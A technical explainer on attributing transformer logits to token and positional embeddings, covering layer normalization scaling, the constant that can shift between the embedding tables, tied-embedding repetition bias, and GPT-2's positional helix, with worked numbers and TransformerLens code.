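Normalizing each component by its own standard deviation gives a false total. In the worked example, the standard deviations are about 1.22 for *e*, 0.71 for *p*, 1.22 for attention and 1 for the MLP layer. Dividing each dot product by the matching number gives

$$2.45 + 1.41 + 2.45 - 1 = 5.31$$

The model's output is 3. Normalizing each vector separately overstates the contributions of short vectors most. It raises the contribution of *p* from 0.5 to 1.41 because *p* is the shortest of the four vectors. The model never normalized *p* by itself, so 1.41 doesn't correspond to anything the model computed.

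TransformerLens avoids this error by default, but its `recompute_ln` option normalizes each entry separately. The option is for the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to the running stream after each layer. At the start of the worked example, the stream is *e* + *p* = (2, 1, −1, −2), and the logit lens gives 2.53, while the contributions of *e* and *p* add up to 2. The logit lens shows what the output would be if the model stopped there, whereas the contributions split the output of the full run.

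A component's contribution can differ from the change in output caused by deleting it, because deletion also changes the standard deviation that divides the stream. In the example, *p* contributes +0.5 to the output of 3. Deleting *p* leaves the stream (2, 1, −2, −1), which lowers the dot product with $u$ from 6 to 5 and the standard deviation from 2 to about 1.58. The output therefore rises to 5/1.58, or about 3.16.

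| Deleted component | Contribution in the full run | Output with the scale frozen | Output with the scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.45 |
| *p* | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.16 |
| Attention | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| MLP | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.13 |

The table keeps the other components fixed, so the last two columns differ only because of the normalization. In a real model, deleting an embedding would also change what the layers compute.

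A short calculation explains the result for *p*. Let $D$ be the logit difference without the final bias, $n$ the width of the model, and $x$ and $v$ the centred stream and component. Shrinking $v$ by a small fraction $t$ lowers the output by approximately

$$t\left(C(v) - D\,\frac{x\cdot v}{n s^2}\right)$$

The first term is the component's contribution. The second corrects for the component's effect on the scale, and the fraction in it is the component's share of the stream's squared length. In the example, *p* supplies a quarter of the squared length but only a sixth of the output. The expression in brackets is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so shrinking *p* by a small amount raises the output.

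The brackets for the four components are 0, −0.25, 0.75 and −0.5, which add up to zero. The sum must be zero because shrinking every component by the same fraction shrinks the whole stream, and normalization cancels that change. A method that lets the scale vary therefore can't split an output of 3 into parts that add up to 3.

The same discrepancy occurs in real models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares each attention head's direct logit attribution with its measured direct effect in GPT-2 small. The two differ in the original model but match in versions without layer normalization. A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* also links the final normalization to self-repair, in which a model partly makes up for the loss of a component.

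How much this matters for an embedding depends on its size relative to the final stream. *Further Comments* suggests treating the scale as a constant in most cases, but taking more care when the part under study makes up a substantial fraction of the stream's norm.

### Moving a contribution from one embedding to the other

Even with the correct scale, the contributions of *e* and *p* have no unique zero point. Choose any vector *c*, add it to every row of the token table and subtract it from every row of the position table. For each token and position, the model then starts from

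$$(e + c) + (p - c) = e + p$$

Every layer receives the same input as before and produces the same output, so the final residual stream is also the same. If the unembedding doesn't share weights with the token embedding, all logits are unchanged.

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so adding *c* to every row of the token table also adds it to every unembedding vector. This shifts every logit by the same amount, the dot product of *c* with the normalized stream, so the probabilities don't change. The direction $u$ doesn't change either, because *c* cancels in $w_A - w_B$. He et al. use the same cancellation, in which a vector shared by all unembedding rows drops out of any combination of logits whose coefficients sum to zero.

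In the worked example, let *c* = (1, 0, −1, 0). The token embedding becomes (3, 0, −2, −1) and the positional embedding becomes (−1, 1, 1, −1). With tied embeddings, every logit rises by 2. The contributions to the logit difference are now:

| Component | Original tables | Shifted tables |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| *p* | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attention | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MLP | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

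The two versions of the model make identical predictions on every text, but *p* adds more to token A's logit in one and more to token B's in the other. The sign of a positional contribution is therefore meaningful only after the analyst chooses a zero point.

An analyst could make *p* zero at one position by setting *c* equal to the positional embedding there. The whole vector would move into the token table, and *p* would contribute nothing to any logit difference at that position. Training may favour one version of the tables, for example through a penalty on large weights, but the model's predictions can't be used to tell which version is correct.

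Moving a constant between the token and positional tables doesn't change any layer's input, because no layer receives one embedding without the other. This isn't true of attention and MLP outputs. For example, moving *c* from the token table to the output of the first attention layer would change that layer's input.

### Comparisons that survive the shift

A constant vector is the only thing the two tables can exchange without changing their sums. Suppose a second pair of tables, $e'$ and $p'$, gives the same sum as the first for every token $v$ and position $i$. Rearranging gives

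$$e'_v - e_v = p_i - p'_i$$

Since the left side doesn't depend on the position and the right side doesn't depend on the token, both must equal the same vector *c* for all tokens and positions.

It follows that differences within one table are fixed. For two tokens $v$ and $w$,

$$(e_v + c) - (e_w + c) = e_v - e_w$$

and the same holds for two positions. An analyst can therefore say how much more one token's embedding favours A over B than another token's does, or how this preference changes from position 5 to position 50. The sum of the contributions of *e* and *p* is fixed too. It is 2 in both versions of the example.

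These comparisons must use the same scale $s$ for both tokens. Suppose a second token has the embedding (1, 0, 0, −1), whose dot product with $u$ is 1. With $s$ = 2, the first and second tokens contribute 1.5 and 0.5 with the original tables and 2.5 and 1.5 with the shifted ones, so the difference is 1 in both cases.

If the second token comes from a run with $s$ = 4, its contribution is 0.25 with the original tables and 0.75 with the shifted ones. The difference from the first token is then 1.25 with the original tables and 1.75 with the shifted ones. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing the dot products before dividing by $s$, or by dividing both by the same value.

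### Measuring from the mean embedding

Comparing tokens in pairs is impractical with a vocabulary of 50,257, so it helps to compare every token with the same reference. A natural choice is the mean token embedding $\bar e$, which is the average of all rows in the token table. With the mean positional embedding $\bar p$, the input splits into three parts:

$$e + p = (e - \bar e) + (p - \bar p) + (\bar e + \bar p)$$

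In this section, $\bar e$ and $\bar p$ are vectors. The first part measures how this token differs from the average token, and the second measures how this position differs from the average position. The third is the same for every token at every position.

The shift adds *c* to every token embedding and therefore to their mean, so $e - \bar e$ stays the same. It also subtracts *c* from every positional embedding and from their mean, so $p - \bar p$ stays the same. In $\bar e + \bar p$, the added and subtracted *c* cancel. All three parts are therefore the same for either version of the tables.

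In the worked example, suppose the mean token embedding is (0, 1, −1, 0) and the mean positional embedding is (−1, 0, 0, 1). The contributions become:

| Part | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Token relative to its mean | (2, −1, 0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Position relative to its mean | (1, 1, 0, −2) | 1.0 |
| Constant | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.5 |

The total is still 2, but relative to the means, the position contributes twice as much as the token. The raw contributions were 1.5 for the token and 0.5 for the position. The constant belongs to neither embedding, so it should have its own entry.

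The following code adds this split to the earlier TransformerLens example:

```python
import torch

e_mean = model.W_E.mean(dim=0)
p_mean = model.W_pos.mean(dim=0)
e = cache["hook_embed"]
p = cache["hook_pos_embed"]

three = torch.stack([
    e - e_mean,
    p - p_mean,
    (e_mean + p_mean).expand_as(e),
])
print(cache.logit_attrs(three, " Mary", " John")[:, 0, -1])
```

The analyst must still choose how to compute the means. The code gives every vocabulary item the same weight, so a token that almost never occurs counts as much as " the". If tokens were instead weighted by their frequency in a body of text, the token part would average to zero over that text, for a given logit difference and scale. The position mean could cover all 1,024 positions or only those in the prompts under study.

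Any such average removes the dependence on *c*, as long as its weights add up to 1. Different averages still give different figures for the same token, so results are comparable only if they use the same average.

### Three kinds of centring

Subtracting the mean embedding is easy to confuse with two other operations that analysts also call centring.

| Operation | What it averages | Effect on the contribution of *e* to a logit difference |
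|---|---|---|
| Centring over the width | The 768 entries of one vector | Removes a part of *e* that the final normalization would remove anyway |
| Centring the unembedding | The unembedding vectors of all tokens | None |
| Measuring from the mean embedding | The token embeddings of all tokens | Moves the part shared by all tokens into the constant |

Centring over the width, which subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries, doesn't determine the split between *e* and *p*. In the worked example, the entries of *c* = (1, 0, −1, 0) sum to zero, so centring leaves *c* unchanged, and the contributions can still be 1.5 and 0.5 or 2.5 and −0.5.

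Centring the unembedding subtracts the mean of the unembedding vectors from each of them, which makes the average logit zero. This changes the attribution of a single logit into that of a mean-centred logit, but it doesn't affect logit differences because the subtracted vector cancels. In GPT-2, the unembedding vectors are the rows of the token table, so before the gain is folded in, the subtracted vector is $\bar e$, which is also the baseline for *e*. Centring subtracts it only from the vectors that compute the logits, not from the token embedding in the residual stream.

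By default, the older TransformerLens loading function centres the embeddings over the width and centres the unembedding, but it doesn't subtract the mean vector from *e* or *p*. The "embed" and "pos_embed" contributions from `logit_attrs` therefore depend on how training divided the constant between the two tables.

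## What the token embedding contributes directly

A transformer with no layers shows what a token embedding can do by itself. Such a model looks up the embedding of the current token $t$ and multiplies it by the unembedding. Leaving out position and normalization, the logit of a candidate next token $A$ is

$$z_A = w_A \cdot e_t$$

where $w_A$ is the unembedding vector of $A$. Elhage and colleagues call this route the direct path. It also exists in deeper models.

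### Follow-on frequencies

Without attention, a model has no information about earlier tokens, so it must make the same prediction every time $t$ occurs. The training loss determines which prediction is best. Let $f(A \mid t)$ be the fraction of occurrences of $t$ in the training text that have $A$ as the next token. The average loss after $t$ is

$$-\sum_A f(A \mid t)\,\log P(A \mid t)$$

and it is smallest when $P$ equals $f$. The ideal logits are therefore the logarithms of these follow-on frequencies, plus any constant. If " butter" comes after " peanut" 40 times and " allergy" 10 times, the ideal logit difference is the logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

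A model of GPT-2 small's width can only approximate these values. A table of all token pairs would have about 2.5 billion entries, while separate embedding and unembedding tables with 768 numbers per token have 77 million in total. Elhage and colleagues compare this to Levy and Goldberg's 2014 observation that many early word embeddings amount to a factorized table of log-likelihoods.

### What the layers leave over

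In a deeper model, the direct path still depends only on the last token, but other components can use that token too. Training adjusts the direct path and these components together, so the direct path needs to supply only the part of the follow-on frequencies that the others don't.

Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path in larger models as a kind of residual. It often seems to help with pairs that general grammatical rules don't explain, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The following invented logits show how this could work for a prompt that ends in "Barack":

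| Source | " Obama" | " Smith" | " the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers: a surname often comes after a first name | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Direct path | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The direct path supplies 3 of the 8 logits by which " Obama" exceeds " the", but all 6 by which " Obama" exceeds " Smith", because the general rule raises both surnames' logits equally. The same embedding can look like a minor or a decisive contributor, depending on which token " Obama" is compared with.

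The table also shows why an analyst can't infer a deep model's follow-on frequencies from its embedding tables. The direct path alone gives " the" a higher logit than " Smith", but the full model gives " Smith" the higher logit.

Part of an embedding may have no direct effect on the output. Elhage and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to the embedding and unembedding tables of their models. In wide models, each table used mainly a small fraction of the available dimensions. When they analysed the two tables together, they found some dimensions that both used and others that only one used.

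Any part of *e* that lies in dimensions the unembedding doesn't use adds nothing to the logits directly, but later layers can still use it to identify the token. Separate embedding and unembedding tables therefore let a model store a token's identity without affecting the prediction until a layer acts on it.

### Measuring the direct path by its loss

Direct logit attribution describes one prediction at a time. In their term-importance analysis, Elhage and colleagues instead asked how much each kind of path reduces a model's average loss. The method suits small models with attention layers but no MLP layers:

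1. Run the model normally and record every head's attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights frozen, but withhold every head's output from the residual stream. Only the embedding reaches the unembedding. Record the loss.
3. Run it again and add the outputs that the heads computed from the embeddings alone in step 2. The further drop in loss measures the paths that go through a single head.
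4. Repeat the process to include paths through two heads.

The direct path's value is the loss of a uniform guess minus the loss in step 2. A uniform guess over a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's has a loss of about 10.8 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

Freezing the attention weights makes no difference in step 2, where no head affects the output, but it matters from step 3 onwards because the heads would otherwise compute new attention weights from an incomplete stream. If the attention weights are frozen and normalization is left out, the output of an attention-only model is linear in the embeddings and can be written as a sum of paths.

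The loss reduction credited to each path depends on the order in which an analyst adds the paths. In an invented model with four vocabulary items, the direct path raises the correct token's logit by 1.10 and the heads raise it by 1.39. A uniform guess has a loss of 1.39 nats, and the full model has a loss of 0.22.

| Order | Reduction from the direct path | Reduction from the heads |
|---|---|---|
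| Direct path, then heads | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Heads, then direct path | 0.34 | 0.83 |

The direct path adds 1.10 to the logit in either order, but the loss reduction credited to it halves when the heads are added first. This is because each further increase in the logit reduces the loss by less as the probability approaches 1. The term-importance procedure adds the direct path first, so in a case like this one it credits the direct path with the larger of the two reductions.

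The procedure doesn't fully carry over to GPT-2. Its MLP layers are nonlinear, so freezing the attention weights no longer splits the model into separate paths. GPT-2's direct path can also predict poorly without corrections from the model's layers, because GPT-2 uses the same table to embed tokens and to compute output logits.

### Tied embeddings favour repetition

Elhage and colleagues point out that a language model's unembedding should not invert its embedding, despite what the name suggests. If it did, a model without layers would predict the current token again instead of the next one.

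GPT-2 has little freedom to avoid this problem because its tied embeddings use one table for both steps. Before normalization, the direct contribution of *e* to the current token's logit is therefore

$$e_t \cdot e_t = \lVert e_t \rVert^2$$

With tied embeddings, a token's direct score for itself is the squared length of its embedding, which can't be negative. Another token can still get a higher direct score if its embedding is longer. With $e_A = (2, 0)$ and $e_B = (3, 1)$, the direct score after A is 4 for A and 6 for B.

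Looking at both tokens of a pair gives a firmer result. After A, the direct path favours A over B by $(e_A - e_B)\cdot e_A$. After B, it favours B over A by $(e_B - e_A)\cdot e_B$. Adding the two gives

$$(e_A - e_B)\cdot e_A + (e_B - e_A)\cdot e_B = \lVert e_A - e_B \rVert^2$$

In the example, the two preferences are −2 and 4, so their sum is 2. The sum is positive for any two different embeddings, so the direct path must favour repetition after at least one of them. The final normalization's gain changes the size of the sum but not its sign, if all the gain's entries are positive and the small correction for centring over the width is negligible. Shifting a constant between the token and positional tables changes the two preferences by opposite amounts and leaves their sum unchanged.

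Real text seldom repeats a word immediately. For GPT-2 to prefer " Obama" after " Barack" and something other than " Obama" after " Obama", its attention and MLP layers must outweigh the token embedding's direct tendency to favor repeating the current token. Suppose A and B each appear as the current token at the same position, and in each case we subtract the other token's logit from the current token's. When we add the two differences, the contributions of *p* and the final bias cancel because they have opposite signs in the two cases. If both cases have the same scale $s$ and the model prefers the other token each time, the layers' two contributions must add up to less than $-\lVert e_A - e_B \rVert^2 / s$.

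Tying also makes the direct scores independent of word order. The dot product of two rows is the same in either order, so " York" after " New" gets the same score as " New" after " York". The probabilities can still differ because each token has its own set of competing scores. But symmetric scores are a poor fit for many sets of next-token frequencies, and the layers have to make up the difference.

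The preference for repetition can be calculated for any pair of tokens in GPT-2. Using the model from the earlier TransformerLens examples:

```python
E, U = model.W_E, model.W_U
a = model.to_single_token(" Barack")
b = model.to_single_token(" Obama")

after_a = E[a] @ (U[:, a] - U[:, b])
after_b = E[b] @ (U[:, b] - U[:, a])
print(after_a.item(), after_b.item())
print((after_a + after_b).item())
```

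The first line of output gives the preference for repeating each token, and the second gives the sum of these preferences. Dividing these figures by the scale $s$ from a particular run converts them to logits.

The token embedding may also directly favour tokens similar to the input token. In Qwen3.5-2B, He and colleagues searched for the unembedding rows closest in direction to "bug" minus "insect". These were mostly different spellings of "bug", with a cosine similarity of 0.49 for " Bug" and 0.42 for " bugs". In a tied model with the same arrangement, the embedding of " Bug" at the end of a prompt would directly favour "bug" over "insect", whether the text was about software or insects.

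Tied embeddings are still in use. He et al. report that the Gemma 4 models they tested have them, while Ministral 3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 have separate tables. With separate tables, the proof that the two preferences have a positive sum doesn't apply, and training can make the direct scores asymmetric.

### The input's share of BERT's output

Follow-on frequencies describe what the direct path is useful for, but not how much of the final vector it makes up. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, measured this for BERT. They write each output vector as

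$$x = i + h + f + c$$

where $i$ comes from the input embeddings, $h$ from the attention layers, $f$ from the MLP layers and $c$ from the biases. The term $c$ also contains the means that the normalizations subtract. When they computed the four terms separately and added them, the result matched BERT's own output to within about one ten-millionth per entry.

Because the 12-layer BERT normalizes its running sum 24 times, the input term is

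$$i = \frac{g_1 \odot g_2 \odot \cdots \odot g_{24}}{s_1\, s_2 \cdots s_{24}} \odot x_0$$

where $x_0$ is the input vector, $g_k$ is the gain of normalization $k$ and $s_k$ is its divisor at this position. If every gain were 1 and every divisor 1.1, the 24 normalizations would leave only about a tenth of the input's original length. The last attention layer's output goes through just two normalizations, and the last MLP layer's output goes through one.

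To compare the terms, Mickus and colleagues project each one onto the complete output. The share of a term $v$ is

$$\mu(v) = \frac{x \cdot v}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

The shares add up to 1, though a single share can be negative or greater than 1. A term gets a large share if it is long and points in roughly the same direction as the output.

They applied this measure to 10,000 English sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The input term dominated the early layers, then declined quickly to 0.045 at the last layer. The MLP term had a share of 0.4 or more in most layers, while the attention term's average never rose above 0.3. The biases made up as much as 23% of the final output.

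Mickus and colleagues suggest that the decline explains why lower layers usually do better on tasks about words in isolation. They also think the MLP term's share is large partly because its place in each layer means it goes through fewer normalizations than the attention term.

The figure of 0.045 is for the token, positional and segment embeddings combined, which Mickus and colleagues treat as one term. The three embeddings could have shares of 0.07, −0.02 and −0.005, for example, which add up to 0.045. All three go through the same normalizations, so the formula could separate them without a new approximation.

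Nor does a small share imply a small effect on a particular prediction. In the four-number example from the previous section, the two measures give different results:

| Component | Share of the final vector | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *p* | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| MLP | 0 | −0.17 |

The MLP output is perpendicular to the final vector, so its share of that vector is zero, but it still lowers the logit difference by 0.5. The two measures can differ because the share depends on the final vector's overall direction and length, while the logit difference depends only on the vector's component along one direction.

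BERT's low figure also can't be used as an estimate of GPT-2's. The token embedding's share in GPT-2 can fall only because the layers add other vectors, whereas BERT's input also shrinks at many of the normalizations if their divisors exceed their gains.

The decomposition counts the token's indirect influence in the other terms. Mickus and colleagues tested whether the MLP term could be divided further by fitting a linear map from each MLP layer's input to its output, but the map left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. Much of what BERT computes from a token may therefore appear in $f$, even when the token's own vector contributes almost nothing to the sum.

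### Logit differences in two 2026 studies

Two studies from 2026 use direct logit attribution to split logit differences in recent language models. Both include the embedding in their sums, but neither reports a value for it alone.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn a labelling rule from examples in a prompt. Each example has a sentence, an arrow and a label, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The last line stops after the arrow, and the model must supply the label. They define the margin as the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, which equals the logit difference when the labels are single tokens.

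The sum of all contributions differed from the model's actual margin by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 nats in SmolLM3-3B. The split is exact in theory, so these differences presumably come from running the models in 16-bit arithmetic.

For prompts with twelve examples, Qwen3-4B had an average margin of 0.68 nats:

| Source | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|
| Attention in layers 30–35 | 0.66 |
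| Attention in layers 21–29 | 0.14 |
| Late MLP layers | −0.11 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | −0.01 |

The remainder covers the embedding, the earlier attention layers and the other MLP layers. It is smaller than the average discrepancy in the calculation, so it gives no reliable value for the embedding. Larger contributions may also cancel within it.

He et al. looked at a single prompt in Qwen3.5-2B, "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to". The model favoured "verify" over "assume" by 4.31 logits. Their attribution combines the embedding and layers 0–13 into one entry, so it doesn't show the embedding's own contribution, which could be large and opposite to that of the layers.

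He and colleagues learned a set of features from the unembedding rows, each a direction shared by a group of related tokens. The final layer contributed only 0.7 logits in favour of "verify". Within that layer, features related to verification and checking contributed 3.5 logits, but other features, including some for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of this. The same calculation could split the contribution of *e*, because it works for any vector in the sum.

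### When every prompt ends in the same token

Gao and Gao's prompts all end in the same arrow token. If each label is correct half the time, the contribution of that token's embedding nearly cancels in the average margin, as it did in the prompts about John and Mary. Even a contribution of 0.3 nats would nearly cancel, though no single attention head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 nats.

A shared final token also can't explain why two prompts get different answers. Gao and Gao replaced the sentence before the last arrow with one of the opposite class, which moved the margin by −1.33 nats. The last token was still the arrow and the two labels were the same, so *e* and its dot product with the direction $u$ didn't change. Its contribution could change only through the scale, and if the scale rose by 5%, a contribution of 0.3 nats would fall by about 0.01. The layers must account for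 the rest of the change. Gao and Gao attribute −1.12 nats to attention in layers 30–35, −0.36 to attention in layers 21–29, and +0.25 to the late MLP layers.

The prompt from He and colleagues has the same limitation. Its last token is " to", whose embedding can reflect how often "verify" and "assume" follow it in general. The embedding's dot product with $u$ would be the same if the prompt said that someone had already checked the source.

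Measuring what token embeddings contribute requires prompts that end in different tokens, with the same two candidates each time. An analyst could compare " butter" with " juice" after " peanut" and after " orange". The difference between the two dot products, before dividing by the scale, shows how much more the embedding of " peanut" favours " butter" over " juice" than the embedding of " orange" does.

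## What the positional embedding contributes directly

Two prompts with the same number of tokens end with the same positional embedding *p*, whatever their words. So, apart from the final scale, *p* directly adds the same 50,257 values, one for each token in the vocabulary, to the logits of every text that ends at a given position. This can make some tokens more likely at position 5 than at position 500.

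As before, let $u$ be the direction that favours token A over token B, and $s$ the frozen scale. At a common scale, the direct preference for A over B differs between positions $i$ and $j$ by

$$\frac{u\cdot(p_i-p_j)}{s}$$

Subtracting the positional embedding's contribution at one position from its contribution at another removes the arbitrary constant that can be moved between the token and position tables. Suppose $u\cdot p$ is 0.6 at position 5 and −0.4 at position 500, and the scale is 2. The positional embedding then adds 0.5 more to the logit difference between A and B at position 5 than at position 500, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.65. At that scale, the factor is the same for any text.

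### What a useful shift would be

If a model could use only the position, its best logits would be the logarithms of how often each token comes next at that position. These frequencies depend on how the developers split the training text. If every training window starts at the beginning of a document, titles and datelines are more common at early positions. If the windows start at arbitrary places in a long stream of text, positions 300 and 700 have the same token frequencies, so the positional embedding should ideally shift the logits by the same amount at both.

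The positional embedding might also shift the output because early positions have little context. After only one or two tokens, the predicted probabilities should stay close to the overall frequencies of words, and *p* could help by raising the logits of common tokens at the first few positions. The attention and MLP layers could also do this, so only measurement can show how much *p* contributes.

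Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for GPT-2 or a similar model. Most studies of learned position tables have addressed other questions. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020), for example, examines whether the vectors in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 can represent absolute positions. Wang's preprint *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) comes closer by scoring how well each part of a model lines up with the parts that read from it. Its 18 classes of connection include position table to attention head and attention head to unembedding, but not position table to unembedding.

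### Calculating the shift

Wang's score, the coupling coefficient, extends easily to the missing connection. Let $P$ be the position table, with one row per position, and $U$ the unembedding with the final gain folded in. The coefficient is

$$C = \frac{\lVert PU\rVert}{\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert U\rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. $C$ lies between 0 and 1. If the two tables had random orientations in 768 dimensions, $C^2$ would average 1/768, so $C$ would be about 0.036.

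The matrix $PU$ contains the dot product of every positional embedding with every unembedding vector. The typical direct shift in logits is therefore $C$ times the product of the root-mean-square lengths of the two kinds of vector, divided by $s$. In a made-up example with lengths of 3 and 4, a scale $s$ of 2 and $C$ at chance level, the shift is about 0.22 logits, which changes a token's odds by about a quarter.

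The code below computes both quantities, using the model and stored run from the earlier TransformerLens examples. It first subtracts the mean positional embedding and the mean unembedding vector, so the results reflect differences between positions and between tokens.

```python
P = model.W_pos - model.W_pos.mean(dim=0)
U = model.W_U - model.W_U.mean(dim=1, keepdim=True)
shift = P @ U

C2 = shift.pow(2).sum() / (P.pow(2).sum() * U.pow(2).sum())
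print(768 * C2.item())

s = cache["ln_final.hook_scale"][0, -1].item()
print((shift.std(dim=1) / s)[[1, 10, 100, 500, 1000]])
```

The first number would be about 1 at chance level. The second line of output gives the typical size of the logit shift at five positions. A value of 0.1 would mean that position alone typically changes a token's odds by about 10% compared with an average position.

The code takes its scale from a single short prompt. A published measurement should average over many texts and use the scale at the position being measured. It should also report common tokens separately, because the code gives very rare tokens the same weight as common ones such as the comma.

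### The helix in the position table

The position table has a simple shape, which limits how the direct shift can change along a text. In GPT-2 small, three principal components account for about 90% of the variation among the 1,024 position vectors. Plotted on these components, the vectors follow a helix in order of position.

A helix combines steady movement in one direction with rotation in two others. As a formula, the vector for position $i$ is approximately

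$$p_i \approx a + i\,b + \cos(\omega i)\,c + \sin(\omega i)\,d$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are fixed vectors and $\omega$ sets the speed of rotation. In GPT-2 small, one turn takes about half of the 1,024 positions.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed Findings of NAACL, provides the best support for this description. It studied first-layer attention in GPT-2 and identified a linear component and a sinusoidal component in the model's position table. A helix has both components, although the paper was written to explain why attention favours nearby tokens.

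The blog post *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows a helix in a much smaller model. It suggests that this shape lets an attention head attend a few positions back by applying roughly the same transformation at every position.

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found a related pattern in GPT-2's middle layers. They averaged the residual streams there over 128 book passages and plotted six principal components in pairs. All 15 plots showed a clear progression with position. These streams contain layer outputs as well as *p*, so the plots are weaker evidence about the table. The preprint lists the model as GPT-2 Large but numbers its blocks from 0 to 11, which fits GPT-2 small.

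Not every learned position table looks like this. Among Meta's OPT models, the 350-million-parameter version has periodic similarities between positions much like GPT-2's, but the 125-million version and the larger ones don't.

Where the helix does hold, taking the dot product of the formula with $u$ gives the direct preference for A over B at each position:

$$u\cdot p_i \approx \alpha + \beta i + \rho\cos(\omega i + \varphi)$$

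So for every pair of tokens, the direct effect of *p* is roughly a straight line plus a wave. The wave has a period of 512 positions, so one step along the text changes it by at most about 1.2% of its height $\rho$. The positional embedding therefore can't strongly favour a full stop at position 40 and a comma at position 41.

There is no obvious reason why one word should be more likely than another at position 100 of an English text, less likely at 356 and more likely again at 612. If a model predicts well, either the wave is small for most pairs of tokens or the layers cancel it. This is a reason to expect a small direct effect in the middle of the window, but the effect still has to be calculated.

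### Unusual vectors at both ends

The smooth curve breaks down at the start. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) plots the lengths of the positional vectors in GPT-2 small, medium and large, which vary only moderately after roughly the first 100 positions. The two-layer model has a similar pattern, with longer vectors at the start and nearly constant lengths later.

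Position 0's embedding also differs from its neighbours' in direction. In the two-layer model, its dot products with the embeddings of nearby positions are small and negative, while other neighbouring positions have positive dot products with each other. The post offers two possible reasons: training texts may always have begun with the same special token, and position 0 is the only one with no earlier position to attend to.

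These irregularities matter for attribution because hand-written test prompts are usually short. The prompts about John and Mary end at position 14, well inside the unusual range, so the contribution of *p* measured on them is weak evidence of its contribution at position 500.

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) show how much attention can depend on the positional embedding for position 0. In the layers of GPT-2 small they studied, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text gave position 0 an average attention weight of 0.563. Replacing position 0's positional embedding with position 1's reduced this average to 0.017, while setting the first token's token embedding to zero left it at 0.561.

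That influence is indirect. Ran-Milo and colleagues also swapped the positional signals of positions 0 and 1 after the first MLP layer. Swapping the original vectors left the attention weight at 0.557, but swapping the versions transformed by the MLP layer reduced it to 0.035. The later layers therefore depend on the transformed version of *p*, while the direct effect comes only from the original vector.

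The vector for position 1,023, the last in the window, lies close to zero in the two leading components of the two-layer model. This may be because it gets no useful training signal. If a window has 1,024 tokens and each position's target is the next token in the window, the last position has no target, and no later position can attend to it. An analyst should leave this position out when averaging the direct effect over positions.

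### Overlap with the token embeddings

GPT-2 uses its token embeddings as the unembedding vectors, so the direct effect of *p* depends on how closely *p* aligns with them. If *p* were exactly perpendicular to every token embedding, its dot product with each unembedding vector would be zero before the final gain. In the real tables, the positional and token embeddings are fairly close to perpendicular.

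Singular value decomposition ranks perpendicular directions by how much of a table's total squared length lies along each. In GPT-2 small, about 30 of the 768 directions hold most of the position table. The token table spreads over many more, and the strongest position directions mostly line up with the weakest token directions. Anyone can check this from the public weights:

```python
_, size, pos_dirs = torch.linalg.svd(model.W_pos, full_matrices=False)
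_, _, tok_dirs = torch.linalg.svd(model.W_E, full_matrices=False)

print((size[:30]**2).sum() / (size**2).sum())
overlap = (tok_dirs @ pos_dirs[:30].T).pow(2).sum(dim=1)
print(overlap[:20], overlap[-50:])
```

The first output is the fraction of the position table's squared length that lies along its 30 strongest directions. The second is the overlap of individual token directions with those 30, beginning with the 20 strongest token directions and ending with the 50 weakest. If the tables were unrelated, each overlap would be around 30/768, or 0.04.

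Gibson compared individual vectors and found a maximum cosine similarity of 0.15 between a positional embedding and a token embedding. The maximum occurred for a glitch token, a vocabulary item the model probably saw very rarely in training.

Random vectors in 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, which makes a cosine of 0.15 less remarkable. Wang calculates that two such vectors have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of a cosine above 0.15 or below −0.15, so one random vector would be expected to have a cosine that large, positive or negative, with one or two of 50,257 random token vectors. A maximum of 0.15 across all positions is consistent with training having kept the tables apart, but the comparison of their main directions is stronger evidence.

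### From small overlaps to small logits

*p* may have almost no direct effect in GPT-2. If *p* has length 3 and a token embedding has length 4, their dot product is 1.8 even at an extreme cosine of 0.15, whereas the token embedding's dot product with itself is 16. Before the gain and the final scale, *p* therefore adds far less to the token's logit than the token's own embedding does when it is the current token.

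Small overlaps can still matter when two candidate tokens have similar logits. With the same lengths, cosines of 0.1 for token A and −0.1 for token B give a difference of 2.4. Dividing by a scale of 2 leaves 1.2 logits, which would more than triple the odds of A over B.

The final gain multiplies each entry separately, so it can make perpendicular vectors overlap. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 0, but applying a gain of (2, 1) to one of them changes it to 1. This can't happen if the two vectors have no nonzero entries in common, because each product is then zero whatever the gain. GPT-2 small is partly protected from this because its strongest position directions are concentrated in roughly 40 of the 768 entries.

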